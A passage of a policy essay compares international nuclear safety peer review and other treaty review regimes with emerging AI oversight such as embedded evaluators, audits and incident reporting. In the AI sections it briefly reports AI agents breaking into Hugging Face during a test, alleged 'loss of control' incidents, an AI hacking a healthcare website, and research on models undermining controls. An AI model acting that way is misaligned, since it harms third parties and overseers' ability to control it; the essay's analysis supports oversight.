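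The evidence that the staff provide information is much stronger. Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other of endangering Zaporizhzhia, and outsiders have few other ways to check what happens inside. After the May strike, Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, blamed a Ukrainian drone, and Ukraine's military denied it. IAEA staff inspected the building and found damage to its exterior and a metal hatch, along with fragments and the burnt remains of an optical cable. They could establish that something had hit the building, but not who sent it. After the strike near Iran's Bushehr plant, by contrast, the agency reportedly had to rely on Russia for details.

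In December 2026 the Russian news agency Interfax noted that the Ukrainian side had not switched the repaired main power line back on, and said that nobody had given a reason. The IAEA had published one in June, which was that the substation was damaged. Foreign governments also use IAEA reports. The UK government's *Nuclear safety, security and safeguards in Ukraine* (March 2026) based its description of an "increasingly bleak" safety situation on Grossi's report to the board.

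The agency avoids saying who is responsible for an attack. According to the Iranian site Javan Online, Grossi told reporters in November 2026 that the agency can comment only on what it can verify independently and won't join in the two sides' accusations. The same article quotes a spokeswoman for the Russian-run plant, who said that attacks had killed 12 employees since April. Grossi had condemned deadly attacks on the staff without blaming either side. So an army can hit a power line without the IAEA blaming it. But if the agency named attackers, it might lose its access to the plant and its role in arranging repairs. Given how much the ceasefires have achieved, the silence is probably justified.

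Critics' more serious worry is that regular dealings with the occupier make the occupation look normal. The IAEA has to negotiate with Rosatom to keep its team at the plant. In June 2025 Grossi met Ukraine's president in Kyiv and, three days later, Rosatom's head in Kaliningrad, where they discussed how to rotate the staff safely. But the agency follows the UN resolution that rejects Russia's annexation of the region, and its member states have called for Russia to return the plant to Ukraine. Ukraine has the most to lose if the occupation comes to seem normal, yet it has supported the missions. In September 2026 it joined the *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026), which thanked Grossi for the agency's continued presence.

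Ukraine's trust in the IAEA's leadership has since suffered. In November 2026 Grossi chose Alexei Ferapontov, deputy head of the Russian nuclear regulator, to run the agency's nuclear energy department from early 2027. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov in 2023 over licences for the occupied plant. Its foreign and energy ministries called the choice a sign of "institutional weakness" and demanded that Grossi reverse it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA, Energy Ministry express outrage over appointment of Russian official*. Kyiv also alleged a possible conflict of interest, because Grossi wants to become UN secretary-general and Russia can veto candidates. Grossi said he chose Ferapontov for his expertise in nuclear safety, according to UNN's *The head of the IAEA appointed a Russian as his deputy*.

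The department promotes nuclear energy and doesn't run the missions in Ukraine, so Ferapontov's appointment won't necessarily change what staff at the plants report. It is a greater risk to the ceasefires, which depend on both governments trusting the IAEA to broker them. On 1 December 2026, with Zaporizhzhia still relying on diesel generators, Rosatom's head proposed a ceasefire from 5 December to repair the backup power line. *Russia proposes local ceasefire from Dec 5 to repair power line* (2026) reported that Ukraine had not yet replied. There was no evidence that the dispute over Ferapontov was why.

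## What studies of peer review in other treaties and organizations found

Anyone could check whether the ceasefires at Zaporizhzhia led to repairs of the power line. Peacetime reviews rarely have such a clear result, and there have been too few nuclear reviews and accidents to measure the effect statistically. Reviews in some other fields are easier to study because they involve more states and outcomes that change from year to year. Researchers have studied international reviews of torture, money laundering and bribery, and in each field they found that states or companies behaved differently afterwards.

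### Torture

The Convention against Torture works much like the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Each state must report within a year of joining and then at least every four years. A committee of independent experts questions the state's delegation and recommends reforms, but can't punish the state. Unlike the nuclear meetings, the process is open. The committee publishes its recommendations, and campaign groups send it "shadow reports" that challenge the government's account.

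In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (2019), Creamer and Simmons followed 154 parties from 1988 to 2014. They measured each country's record with a score covering torture and related abuses, such as killings and disappearances. The average score across all countries and years is zero, and one unit is one standard deviation, a common measure of how widely scores vary.

States that take part in reviews may differ from those that don't, so Creamer and Simmons first estimated each state's chance of undergoing a review in a given year from factors such as its wealth, political system, past rights record and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to states that were reviewed when that was unlikely, or not reviewed when a review was likely. For example, if eight of ten rich states but only two of ten poor ones undergo a review, each reviewed rich state counts as 1.25 states and each reviewed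 poor one as five. The reviewed group then has the same mix of rich and poor as all twenty states.

After this weighting, a single review raised a state's score two years later by 0.15, which was barely distinguishable from zero. Each additional review in a state's history raised the score by about 0.235, a clearer effect. Creamer and Simmons expected this, because later recommendations are more detailed and governments find it harder to back out of commitments they have repeated in public.

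The effect is surprisingly large, though they call it modest. Ukraine's score rose by 0.185 in the year after the Orange Revolution, and Argentina's rose by 0.267 when a new president purged the leadership of the army and police. It is hard to believe that one more committee hearing usually does as much as these events, so some of the effect probably comes from differences that the weighting missed.

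Creamer and Simmons found that if such a hidden difference had raised reviewed states' scores by 0.1, their result would no longer be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. They describe 0.1 as a bit less than a third of the effect, but it is over 40 per cent of 0.235. It is also only about half of Ukraine's gain in that one year, so a fairly small difference in governments' willingness to reform could be enough.

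Two other findings make the result more believable. Governments with good records were no more likely to report than those with bad ones. The states that never reported started with better scores than the rest, but reporting states later overtook them.

Selection is still a problem, because governments decide whether to join the treaty and, in practice, whether to report. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* argues that researchers should study joining and complying as a joint decision. By the end of 2017, 25 of the torture treaty's 162 parties had never submitted a first report, and another 37 had a later report overdue. Parties to the nuclear treaty have a better reporting record.

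The torture study also helps to explain why nuclear data can't settle the question. If a plant review improved some measure, such as outage hours, by the same 0.235 standard deviations, a simple comparison would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.235², or about 284, reactors in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. That is 568 reactors, and the world has about 440. Following the same reactors for several years would reduce the number needed, but an effect of this size could still easily go unnoticed.

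### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries created, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The standards aren't legally binding, and FATF has only 39 members, but regional bodies have committed many other countries to following them. Its reviews resemble IRRS missions. About five experts from other countries spend roughly ten working days in the host country, then draft a report and discuss it with the government. FATF's members decide the final text.

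The main difference is what happens to a state that does badly. Since 2010 FATF has published lists of states with serious weaknesses. Most are on the "grey list", for states that have promised to fix the problems. FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

In a talk about her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, the political scientist Julia Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009, and more than 100 had them six years later. Within five years, almost all listed countries had passed one, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. She also said that listed countries were eight times likelier to adopt such a law, which probably refers to the rate of adoption at any given time. If a quarter of unlisted countries adopt a law within five years, an eightfold rate would mean that about 90 per cent of listed ones do (1 − 0.75⁸).

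This comparison is relevant to nuclear safety because it shows what a public list may add to an ordinary review. FATF reviewed Germany but did not list it, and Germany took much longer to pass a comprehensive law than some of the listed countries did. Selection doesn't easily explain the result, because the listed countries started behind the others and then overtook them. In 2009, none of the countries that FATF later listed had a strong law, while 20 per cent of those it never listed did.

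But FATF told listed states what they had to fix to get off the list, so a new law may only show that a government met the conditions for removal. Some states also faced other pressure, such as FATF's threat to suspend Turkey's membership. Morse reports that terrorist attacks became fewer and less deadly after countries passed strong laws, but she accepts that this is only a correlation, since a government worried about terrorism may take other measures at the same time. There is no good data on whether money laundering fell.

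In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), Morse argues that international banks enforced FATF's standards by moving resources away from listed states. Customers there faced delays and higher costs, and local banks then lobbied their governments for stricter rules, which banks seldom do. The countries where cross-border banking mattered most complied fastest. In the Philippines, lending from foreign banks hardly changed at first but dropped sharply when FATF threatened a more serious listing.

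Studies disagree about whether money leaves listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, cite one study of 38 tax havens and another of 126 countries that found no consistent effect. A third, based on bank payment records, found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments. Lagarda and Verastegui themselves studied 86 countries, 45 of which FATF had grey-listed. They used machine learning to choose which economic conditions to adjust for, and found that inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP around the time of listing.

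Lagarda and Verastegui also looked for a sudden change when FATF published its decision. By then banks may have known about a country's weaknesses for months, so a sudden drop is more likely to come from the listing itself. Inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at that moment, which supports the first result. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the drop to banks' automated risk systems, many of which are updated only when the official list comes out. Their data cover only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have arrived through cryptocurrency or informal transfers. They also say their results don't show whether listing reduces money laundering.

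Morse's main finding could hold despite this disagreement, because a government that expects to lose foreign money has a reason to change its laws even if the actual loss would be small.

Listing also does harm that is slow to reverse. Lagarda and Verastegui found that only 40 to 70 per cent of the lost inflows returned after a country left the list. Morse says Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks now have one each, partly because of the cost of money-laundering checks. She also says poor people in fragile states can lose all access to banking.

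Reviews may also miss the cause of a problem. In *Reassessing Structural, Contextual Constraints in FATF Evaluations*, Federici examined reports on Argentina, Brazil and Mexico and argues that they treat weak domestic governance as background when it is part of why controls fail. IAEA reviewers made a similar mistake in 2007, when they judged Japan's regulator independent. FATF's latest round of reviews, which began in late 2025, puts more weight on whether laws work in practice.

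### Bribery

Under the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, states must make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials, and they review each other's enforcement. Managers won't admit to paying bribes, so Jensen and Malesky (2018), in *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements*, used a survey technique that doesn't require them to admit it.

In this technique, half the managers see a list of harmless activities and say how many their company has done, without saying which. The other half see the same list with bribery added. If the first group's average is 1.8 and the second's is 2.0, about 20 per cent of the companies paid bribes, though no manager has had to say that theirs did.

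Jensen and Malesky found that companies from the treaty's member states reduced their bribery, compared with rivals from non-member states, after a tougher third round of reviews began in 2010. This is better evidence than the passage of a new law, because it measures what companies did. But other things also changed at the time. Britain, for example, passed a new Bribery Act in 2010. The study therefore can't easily separate the effect of foreign reviewers from that of national prosecutors, whom companies had far more reason to fear.

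Comparing companies from member states with their rivals can also exaggerate success. *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes* (Crippa, Malesky and Picci, 2026) tests the theory that companies from non-member states paid more bribes to take advantage of the limits on their competitors. Suppose 20 per cent of companies in each group pay bribes at first. If the share falls to 15 per cent among member-state companies and rises to 25 per cent among their rivals, the gap of ten percentage points would look like a large success even if the total amount of bribery hadn't changed.

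This problem is less likely in nuclear safety, because making a plant safer in one country doesn't give operators elsewhere a reason to make theirs more dangerous. But a similar shift could happen if strict regulators make reactors more expensive and buyers turn to a supplier that has looser safety requirements.

### Whether states promised only what they would have done anyway

In the 1990s many scholars of international law were optimistic about treaties without sanctions. States mostly kept their promises, and this "managerial school" concluded that help and discussion worked better than punishment. Downs writes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that they considered formal enforcement almost irrelevant.

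In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but argued that states often comply because they wrote treaties that required little more than they would have done anyway.

Suppose ten states would hire 10 per cent more nuclear inspectors without any treaty. If a treaty requires a 10 per cent increase, all ten comply, but the treaty has changed nothing. If it requires 40 per cent, five states might comply and the other five manage only 20 per cent. Compliance is only 50 per cent, but the average increase is 30 per cent, three times what it would have been without the treaty. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that a treaty works.

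This objection undermines much of the nuclear evidence, including high closure rates, because the Convention's duties are deliberately weak and review findings can repeat what a host already planned.

This criticism applies less to the studies in this section, because none of them relies on a compliance rate. Creamer and Simmons measured abuses, and Jensen and Malesky measured bribes. Morse counted laws, but most countries hadn't had strong ones before, so FATF's standards clearly required something new. A treaty can also become more demanding over time. The torture committee's recommendations grow more specific with each round, and a state that joined because the duties seemed easy may later face harder questions.

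Downs and his colleagues also argued that demanding treaties need enforcement, because a state gains more by breaking them. The money-laundering results support this, since states made large changes when they faced a financial penalty. The torture results are evidence against it, but hidden differences between states could explain them more easily than they could explain the other results.

The argument for enforcement is weaker in nuclear safety than in trade or arms control, where a state can profit by cheating while others comply. An owner that neglects a reactor saves money, but its own country usually suffers most from an accident. States therefore have a reason to accept safety advice even if their neighbours ignore it. That reason wasn't enough to make Russia close its RBMK reactors, and Lithuania closed its own because it wanted to join the EU.

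### How reviews change behaviour, and who needs to see the results

Creamer and Simmons, in *The Proof is in the Process*, identify several ways reporting can improve human rights. Officials may come to share the treaty's values or learn how to carry it out, its terms may become part of national law, and people at home may use the reports to demand change. The money-laundering studies identify another mechanism, pressure from banks. These mechanisms depend on different audiences, so a rule that helps one can weaken another.

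| Mechanism | Who must see the findings | Evidence outside nuclear power | Nuclear equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials learn from each other | The host and the reviewers | Documented, but its separate effect is unknown | All the review programmes |
| Officials care what their peers think | Other states or companies | States report more when their neighbours do | WANO's ratings, the Convention's country groups |
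| Critics at home use the findings | The public | Shadow reports on torture, and improvement after repeated reviews | Limited, because many results come out late or not at all |
| Banks and investors react | Markets, in a form they can use quickly | New laws and lower inflows after grey-listing | INPO's insurer |

Confidentiality helps *learning* more than any other mechanism, because officials can admit mistakes without embarrassing their government, but learning is also the hardest to measure. All the torture reviews were public, so Creamer and Simmons couldn't compare them with private ones, and they accept that quiet learning among officials may explain part of the improvement.

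Reputational pressure requires an audience of peers, but not necessarily the public. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) found that whether a state reports on torture depends heavily on whether its neighbours do. INPO used the same kind of pressure when it showed chief executives each other's grades in a private meeting. But the finding about neighbours is only about submitting reports, which is much easier than reform.

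*Domestic critics* need published review documents and information of their own. Between 2007 and 2014, the torture committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each government report. This shows that campaigners used the process, but not that their work reduced torture. Creamer and Simmons expect the mechanism to be weak in stable autocracies, where people risk punishment for speaking out. It could also be weaker for nuclear safety than for torture, because a former prisoner can describe how the police treated him, while few outsiders can tell whether a plant's backup generators would survive a flood.

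Markets need a simple public signal and a reason to act on it. A country is either on FATF's grey list or off it, whereas a bank would find it hard to use a long report with dozens of graded findings, such as those from IRRS missions. Banks also act on the list because national regulators punish them for careless checks. Morse puts fines for such failures at close to $2 billion in 2021. FATF's influence therefore depends partly on governments that can compel banks, much as INPO's depended on the NRC.

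### What nuclear review has in common with the successful cases

The clearest results came from reviews with outside consequences. A listed state risked losing foreign money, and a company that paid bribes risked prosecution. American nuclear plants faced similar pressure from their insurer and the NRC. Most other nuclear reviews have no such consequences. A government that ignores an IRRS report faces no financial penalty, and its own regulator may be the body the reviewers criticized.

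Repetition also seems to matter, at least in the torture study. The Convention on Nuclear Safety and WANO both involve repeated reviews, but OSART rarely returns to the same plant. A single OSART mission may still achieve more than a single hearing on torture because its findings are much more specific.

Nuclear reviewers at least tell their hosts clearly what to change. Clear instructions probably helped FATF too, because a government could see which law would get it off the list. They work best for changes a reviewer can verify on paper, so they may also encourage states to pass laws they don't enforce.

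Nuclear organizations could change publication more easily than the other conditions, but copying the grey list would be risky. Lenders might avoid a country listed for unsafe reactors, which could leave its plants without the money they need for repairs. Publishing reports in time for journalists and opposition politicians to use them would carry less of that risk, but it would do little in countries where neither group can speak freely.

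## What the nuclear record implies for international AI safety cooperation

Nuclear oversight has become a common model in proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI). In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" to oversee the most capable systems. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon backed the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No such agency exists, but AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators in, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious incidents. These arrangements are all nonbinding, so the nuclear record offers some evidence of what they can achieve.

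### Who wants to copy the nuclear model

Many AI governance proposals borrow from the IAEA's binding weapons inspections rather than its safety reviews. Even the inspectors have limited power. As *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, they report to the agency's board, which can't act against a state but can refer it to the UN Security Council. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes adding checks built into computer chips. An international body would negotiate safety standards, the chips would certify that a developer was complying, and auditors would settle disputes. The paper also warns that AI may develop faster than diplomats can negotiate and that companies might capture the new body.

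A few papers do draw on reactor safety. Cha (2024), in *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, uses the IAEA's safety regulations as a guide for regulating AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that auditors assess the safety culture of AI developers, as the IAEA does at nuclear sites. The survey of American plants gives this idea only modest support. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats the IAEA as a blueprint but overstates its powers. It credits the agency with "rigorous inspections" and says that the Convention on Nuclear Safety "ensures" that plants run safely, but the parties to the Convention agreed not to review individual plants.

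Others prefer INPO as a model. David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, argues for it in *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). He wants the largest American AI companies to form a consortium whose experts would review each company, learn about new risks and spread the lessons. Governments would remain responsible for rules and penalties. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, also recommends self-regulation like the nuclear industry's. *Former OpenAI Employee Says AI Should Be Regulated Like Nuclear Power Plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that a former safety lead at OpenAI wants something stricter, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for releases of advanced models.

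According to the think tank CIRSD, Bill Drexel, Michael Depp, Ian J. Stewart, Matt Korda and Divyansh Kaushik are among those who have advised against relying heavily on nuclear governance as a model for AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which supports an IAEA for AI, lists three common objections: states disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, software is intangible while nuclear material is not, and the IAEA has failed. It replies that summits and scientific reports will help build agreement about the danger, and that the IAEA has succeeded in promoting nuclear energy, building consensus on safeguards and detecting violations. The second reply is a reasonable defence of the IAEA, but it doesn't show that the agency's safety reviews work.

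RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima and Nagasaki persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The failure of the Baruch plan in 1946 supports this and suggests that a frightening AI incident wouldn't be enough to produce an international agency either.

Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, also urges attention to the limits of the IAEA model, as do most of the analyses covered by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). According to that review and the Carnegie Endowment, several overlapping institutions may emerge instead of a single agency. Nuclear safety already works this way, through the IAEA, the Convention, WANO, the European Union and national regulators, so this is an objection to the slogan “IAEA for AI” more than to the nuclear example.

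### What exists at the end of 2026

Governments set up an international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, and some members have tested models together to compare their methods. Individual institutes also test products for companies that invite them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the American and British institutes, and reports that the American one found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. This testing resembles an OSART mission because in both cases invited specialists look for specific faults in a working system.

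The newest arrangement gives independent evaluators the kind of access that an AI company's employees have. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pledged to provide it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and that METR would publish its risk assessments (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

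OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organizations, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, but their access is narrower than Altman had promised:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
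- METR will look for misbehaviour in one large training run.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026)).

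Companies and evaluators have also argued over publication. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve full reports. Under the terms Apollo later described, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. On publication, these terms are better than those of an OSART mission, where a government can block the report.

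The White House accord covers more companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's AI company signed it in September. It is voluntary and provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). On 3 December the companies and the administration set deadlines. Each company agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by 31 January (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

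The US-China arrangement is the least developed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an incident alert system to Chinese officials on 20 September and kept chip export controls out of it (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). The two presidents agreed to it later that month. On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, just before the presidents were due to meet in Shenzhen, neither government had said publicly who would staff the system or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

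### How the conditions compare

| Condition | Reactor safety | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed standards | IAEA standards that reviewers judge against | No common standard for companies or for embedded evaluation |
| Stable object to inspect | A plant that keeps its basic design for decades | Models that companies often retrain and replace |
| Regulators with legal powers | National regulators that can close a plant | A voluntary accord in the United States, a binding law in the EU |
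| Shared losses | An accident can threaten every owner | Public alarm affects the industry, but lawsuits target one company |
| Confidentiality against rivals | American utilities hardly competed when INPO began | Companies fear losing valuable secrets |
| Speed of change | Slow enough for reviews years apart | Fast enough to make a review out of date within months |
| Follow-up | Common, though the IAEA needs an invitation | No common schedule |

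The most immediate gap is the lack of standards. An AI evaluator can report that a safeguard failed but, unlike an IAEA team, has no agreed basis for saying that the safeguard should have been better. The accord doesn't fill this gap if each company writes its own minimum standards. An evaluators' association, the AI Evaluator Forum, has at least proposed standards for the reviews themselves. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should control what they write, disclose their terms of access and have no other significant business with the company.

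The lack of a *stable object* is less serious than it seems. A finding about one model may not apply to its successor, but OSART and IRRS teams mostly examine how people work, and a company's rules for monitoring its systems may last longer than any one model. If the company saves a copy of each model, an evaluator can also repeat the same test on the old and new versions, which is impossible with a power plant that has since replaced its pumps and half its staff.

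*Rivalry* is harder to overcome. Victor doubts that AI companies would lend their key staff as American utilities do, and suggests that a review body hire its own engineers. The companies have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would prevent some of the learning that may be a large part of peer review's value. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may be able to share general lessons between them if its contracts allow.

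### Incident reporting and shared losses

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that can act on a computer by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). A reporting system that relied on the developer would therefore have depended on a company that had not yet linked the attack to its agents. A nuclear operator usually knows which reactor has failed, but an AI developer may not know that its system caused an incident, so AI incident reporting needs to accept reports from victims and compare them with developers' records.

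In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is an allegation, and the number depends on what counts as an incident. But if minor incidents are anywhere near that common, researchers could measure progress in AI safety much sooner than in reactor safety. If a company averages 80 independent incidents a year and the underlying rate doesn't change, it has only about a 1 per cent chance of fewer than 60 the next year. A fall to 40 would therefore be strong evidence that the rate had changed. Researchers would need decades to gather similar evidence from a fleet of reactors.

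Two problems with nuclear incident data also apply to AI incident data. Better reporting can raise the number of recorded incidents while safety improves, as with nuclear precursors. Incidents can also share a cause, like the three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting every AI agent in an attack separately would make the data look more informative than they are. A useful register would record each attack once, with its cause, the harm done and how long the company took to notice.

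The US-China channel has a similar problem of definition. The post-Chernobyl treaty on early notification applies to accidents that could release radioactive material across a border, but the two governments haven't published a comparable threshold for AI. A channel between two countries would also leave out many victims in other countries, such as Australia, where an AI system hacked a government healthcare website.

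It is less clear that AI companies *share losses* as nuclear companies do. Bhardwaj calls AI companies hostages of one another, the phrase Rees used about American reactor owners. He writes that one company's disaster could discredit the whole industry, which gives its rivals a reason to restrain it, but that if one company pushes ahead recklessly, its rivals may feel they have to do the same. INPO's members faced the first pressure but little of the second.

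The Hugging Face attack affected OpenAI's rivals, since it was part of the reason Anthropic offered to admit evaluators. But the California suit is against OpenAI alone, and competitors might gain customers from its troubles. Victor thinks that no AI incident so far has been serious enough to produce real self-regulation. The pledges since September suggest that companies will respond to an alarming incident, but OpenAI's narrower terms two months later support his doubts.

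### Five lessons for designing AI reviews

It is hard to tell what WANO and IRRS reviewers added, because WANO's indicators started late and IRRS hosts write action plans in advance. AI companies could avoid both problems by recording a baseline before the first review that covers their incidents, how long they took to detect each one, and which faults they already planned to fix. INPO now collects data continuously and lets owners compare their plants with the rest of the industry, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*.

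With only six signatories, the accord will never provide a large sample, but randomizing the order of audits would help. Suppose three companies were chosen at random to have a full audit first, and all three then improved more than any of the others. If the audits had no effect, the chance of that result would be 1 in 20. This would be weak evidence by the standards of medicine, but nuclear safety has never had evidence even that strong.

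*Hosts shouldn't choose the scope.* The 2007 mission to Japan, for example, didn't discuss tsunamis. OpenAI's assessments also have narrow scopes, although METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. Suppose a company has 20 projects and three have a serious fault. Evaluators who pick five at random have a 60 per cent chance of including at least one of the three, but if the company picks the five, it could leave out all three. A sensible rule would require every review to cover a fixed list of areas and some projects that the evaluators choose.

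*AI evaluators should publish their findings and show how the company closed them.* The IAEA's closure figures include some unfinished work, so AI evaluators should report finished and unfinished work separately and say which findings matter most. Publication should be the default, because making it the default under the Convention roughly doubled the number of public reports. Evaluators may have to withhold details that would help an attacker until the company has fixed the fault.

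Follow-up reviews should be scheduled in advance, because a government that dislikes an IRRS report can avoid a return visit. Japan left advice about inspections unheeded for more than eight years. After an earlier pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring system, the company said it had fixed the faults, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes and the public received only a summary of their 61-page report (The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*). OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another METR review, which could serve as a follow-up if it tests the same weaknesses. The IAEA's usual gap of 18 months or more between a review and its follow-up would be too long for AI. A return visit within a few months, or before the next major model goes into use, would make more sense.

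*Bad results should have consequences.* The reviews with the clearest results, such as those of money laundering, had outside consequences, and INPO was backed by an insurer and the NRC. For AI, insurers could require a satisfactory review, governments could make one a condition of buying a company's products, or a regulator could delay a release. Each option would need evaluators who don't depend on the reviewed company for future work. That could be a problem at OpenAI, which reportedly considered buying Goodfire, according to Mowshowitz.

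### Starting soft or waiting for binding rules

One argument for starting with nonbinding measures is speed. METR had access to Anthropic about a month after the pledge, whereas the Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect ten years after Chernobyl. Donald Trump has said he is reluctant to add new guardrails, so a demand for binding rules might leave the United States with no outside review. China might also refuse to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, but both countries can exchange testing methods without giving up control. The Convention's negotiators accepted weak obligations for a similar reason.

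Nonbinding reviews can also teach governments what to require. Victor argues that reviewers who don't know what to look for can be worse than useless, and most of the expertise is inside the companies. Voluntary arrangements don't have to stay weak. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor points out that INPO was informal and nonbinding at first. It later grew stricter, and parts of the Convention became enforceable law in the EU.

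The opposing case is that nuclear power had strong regulators before it had peer review, while AI would be starting with only the voluntary part. The NRC backed INPO from the start, and some companies still ignored INPO's advice. Victor himself says that AI's biggest problem may be the lack of a credible threat of government intervention. Wheeler's *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* argues that voluntary efforts are not enough to make companies' decisions serve the public interest.

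Voluntary review can also become an excuse for not regulating. The NRC deferred to INPO on management in the 1980s, and a former NRC official says that it has since delegated some of its authority over training too. But *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several new reactor companies are now reluctant to join INPO. Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups* reports that only one of nine had joined. If a regulator relies on a voluntary body, companies that stay out of it may not get a proper check from either. AI companies could likewise point to friendly audits when legislators propose a law. Even where soft duties did become law, the process was slow, with the EU adopting its directive 13 years after the Convention took effect.

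The nuclear record doesn't show that nonbinding mechanisms delayed binding international rules, because the states with large nuclear programmes opposed such rules anyway. The risk of delay is greater where legislators are ready to act. In the United States, where the president is reluctant to act, voluntary reviews probably displace less legislation, and they could produce the evidence that a later law would need. A deadline would limit the risk of delay. The White House is already considering whether to give its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It could commit now to making the accord binding if companies miss the dates they have just accepted, or if their auditors can't publish their findings.
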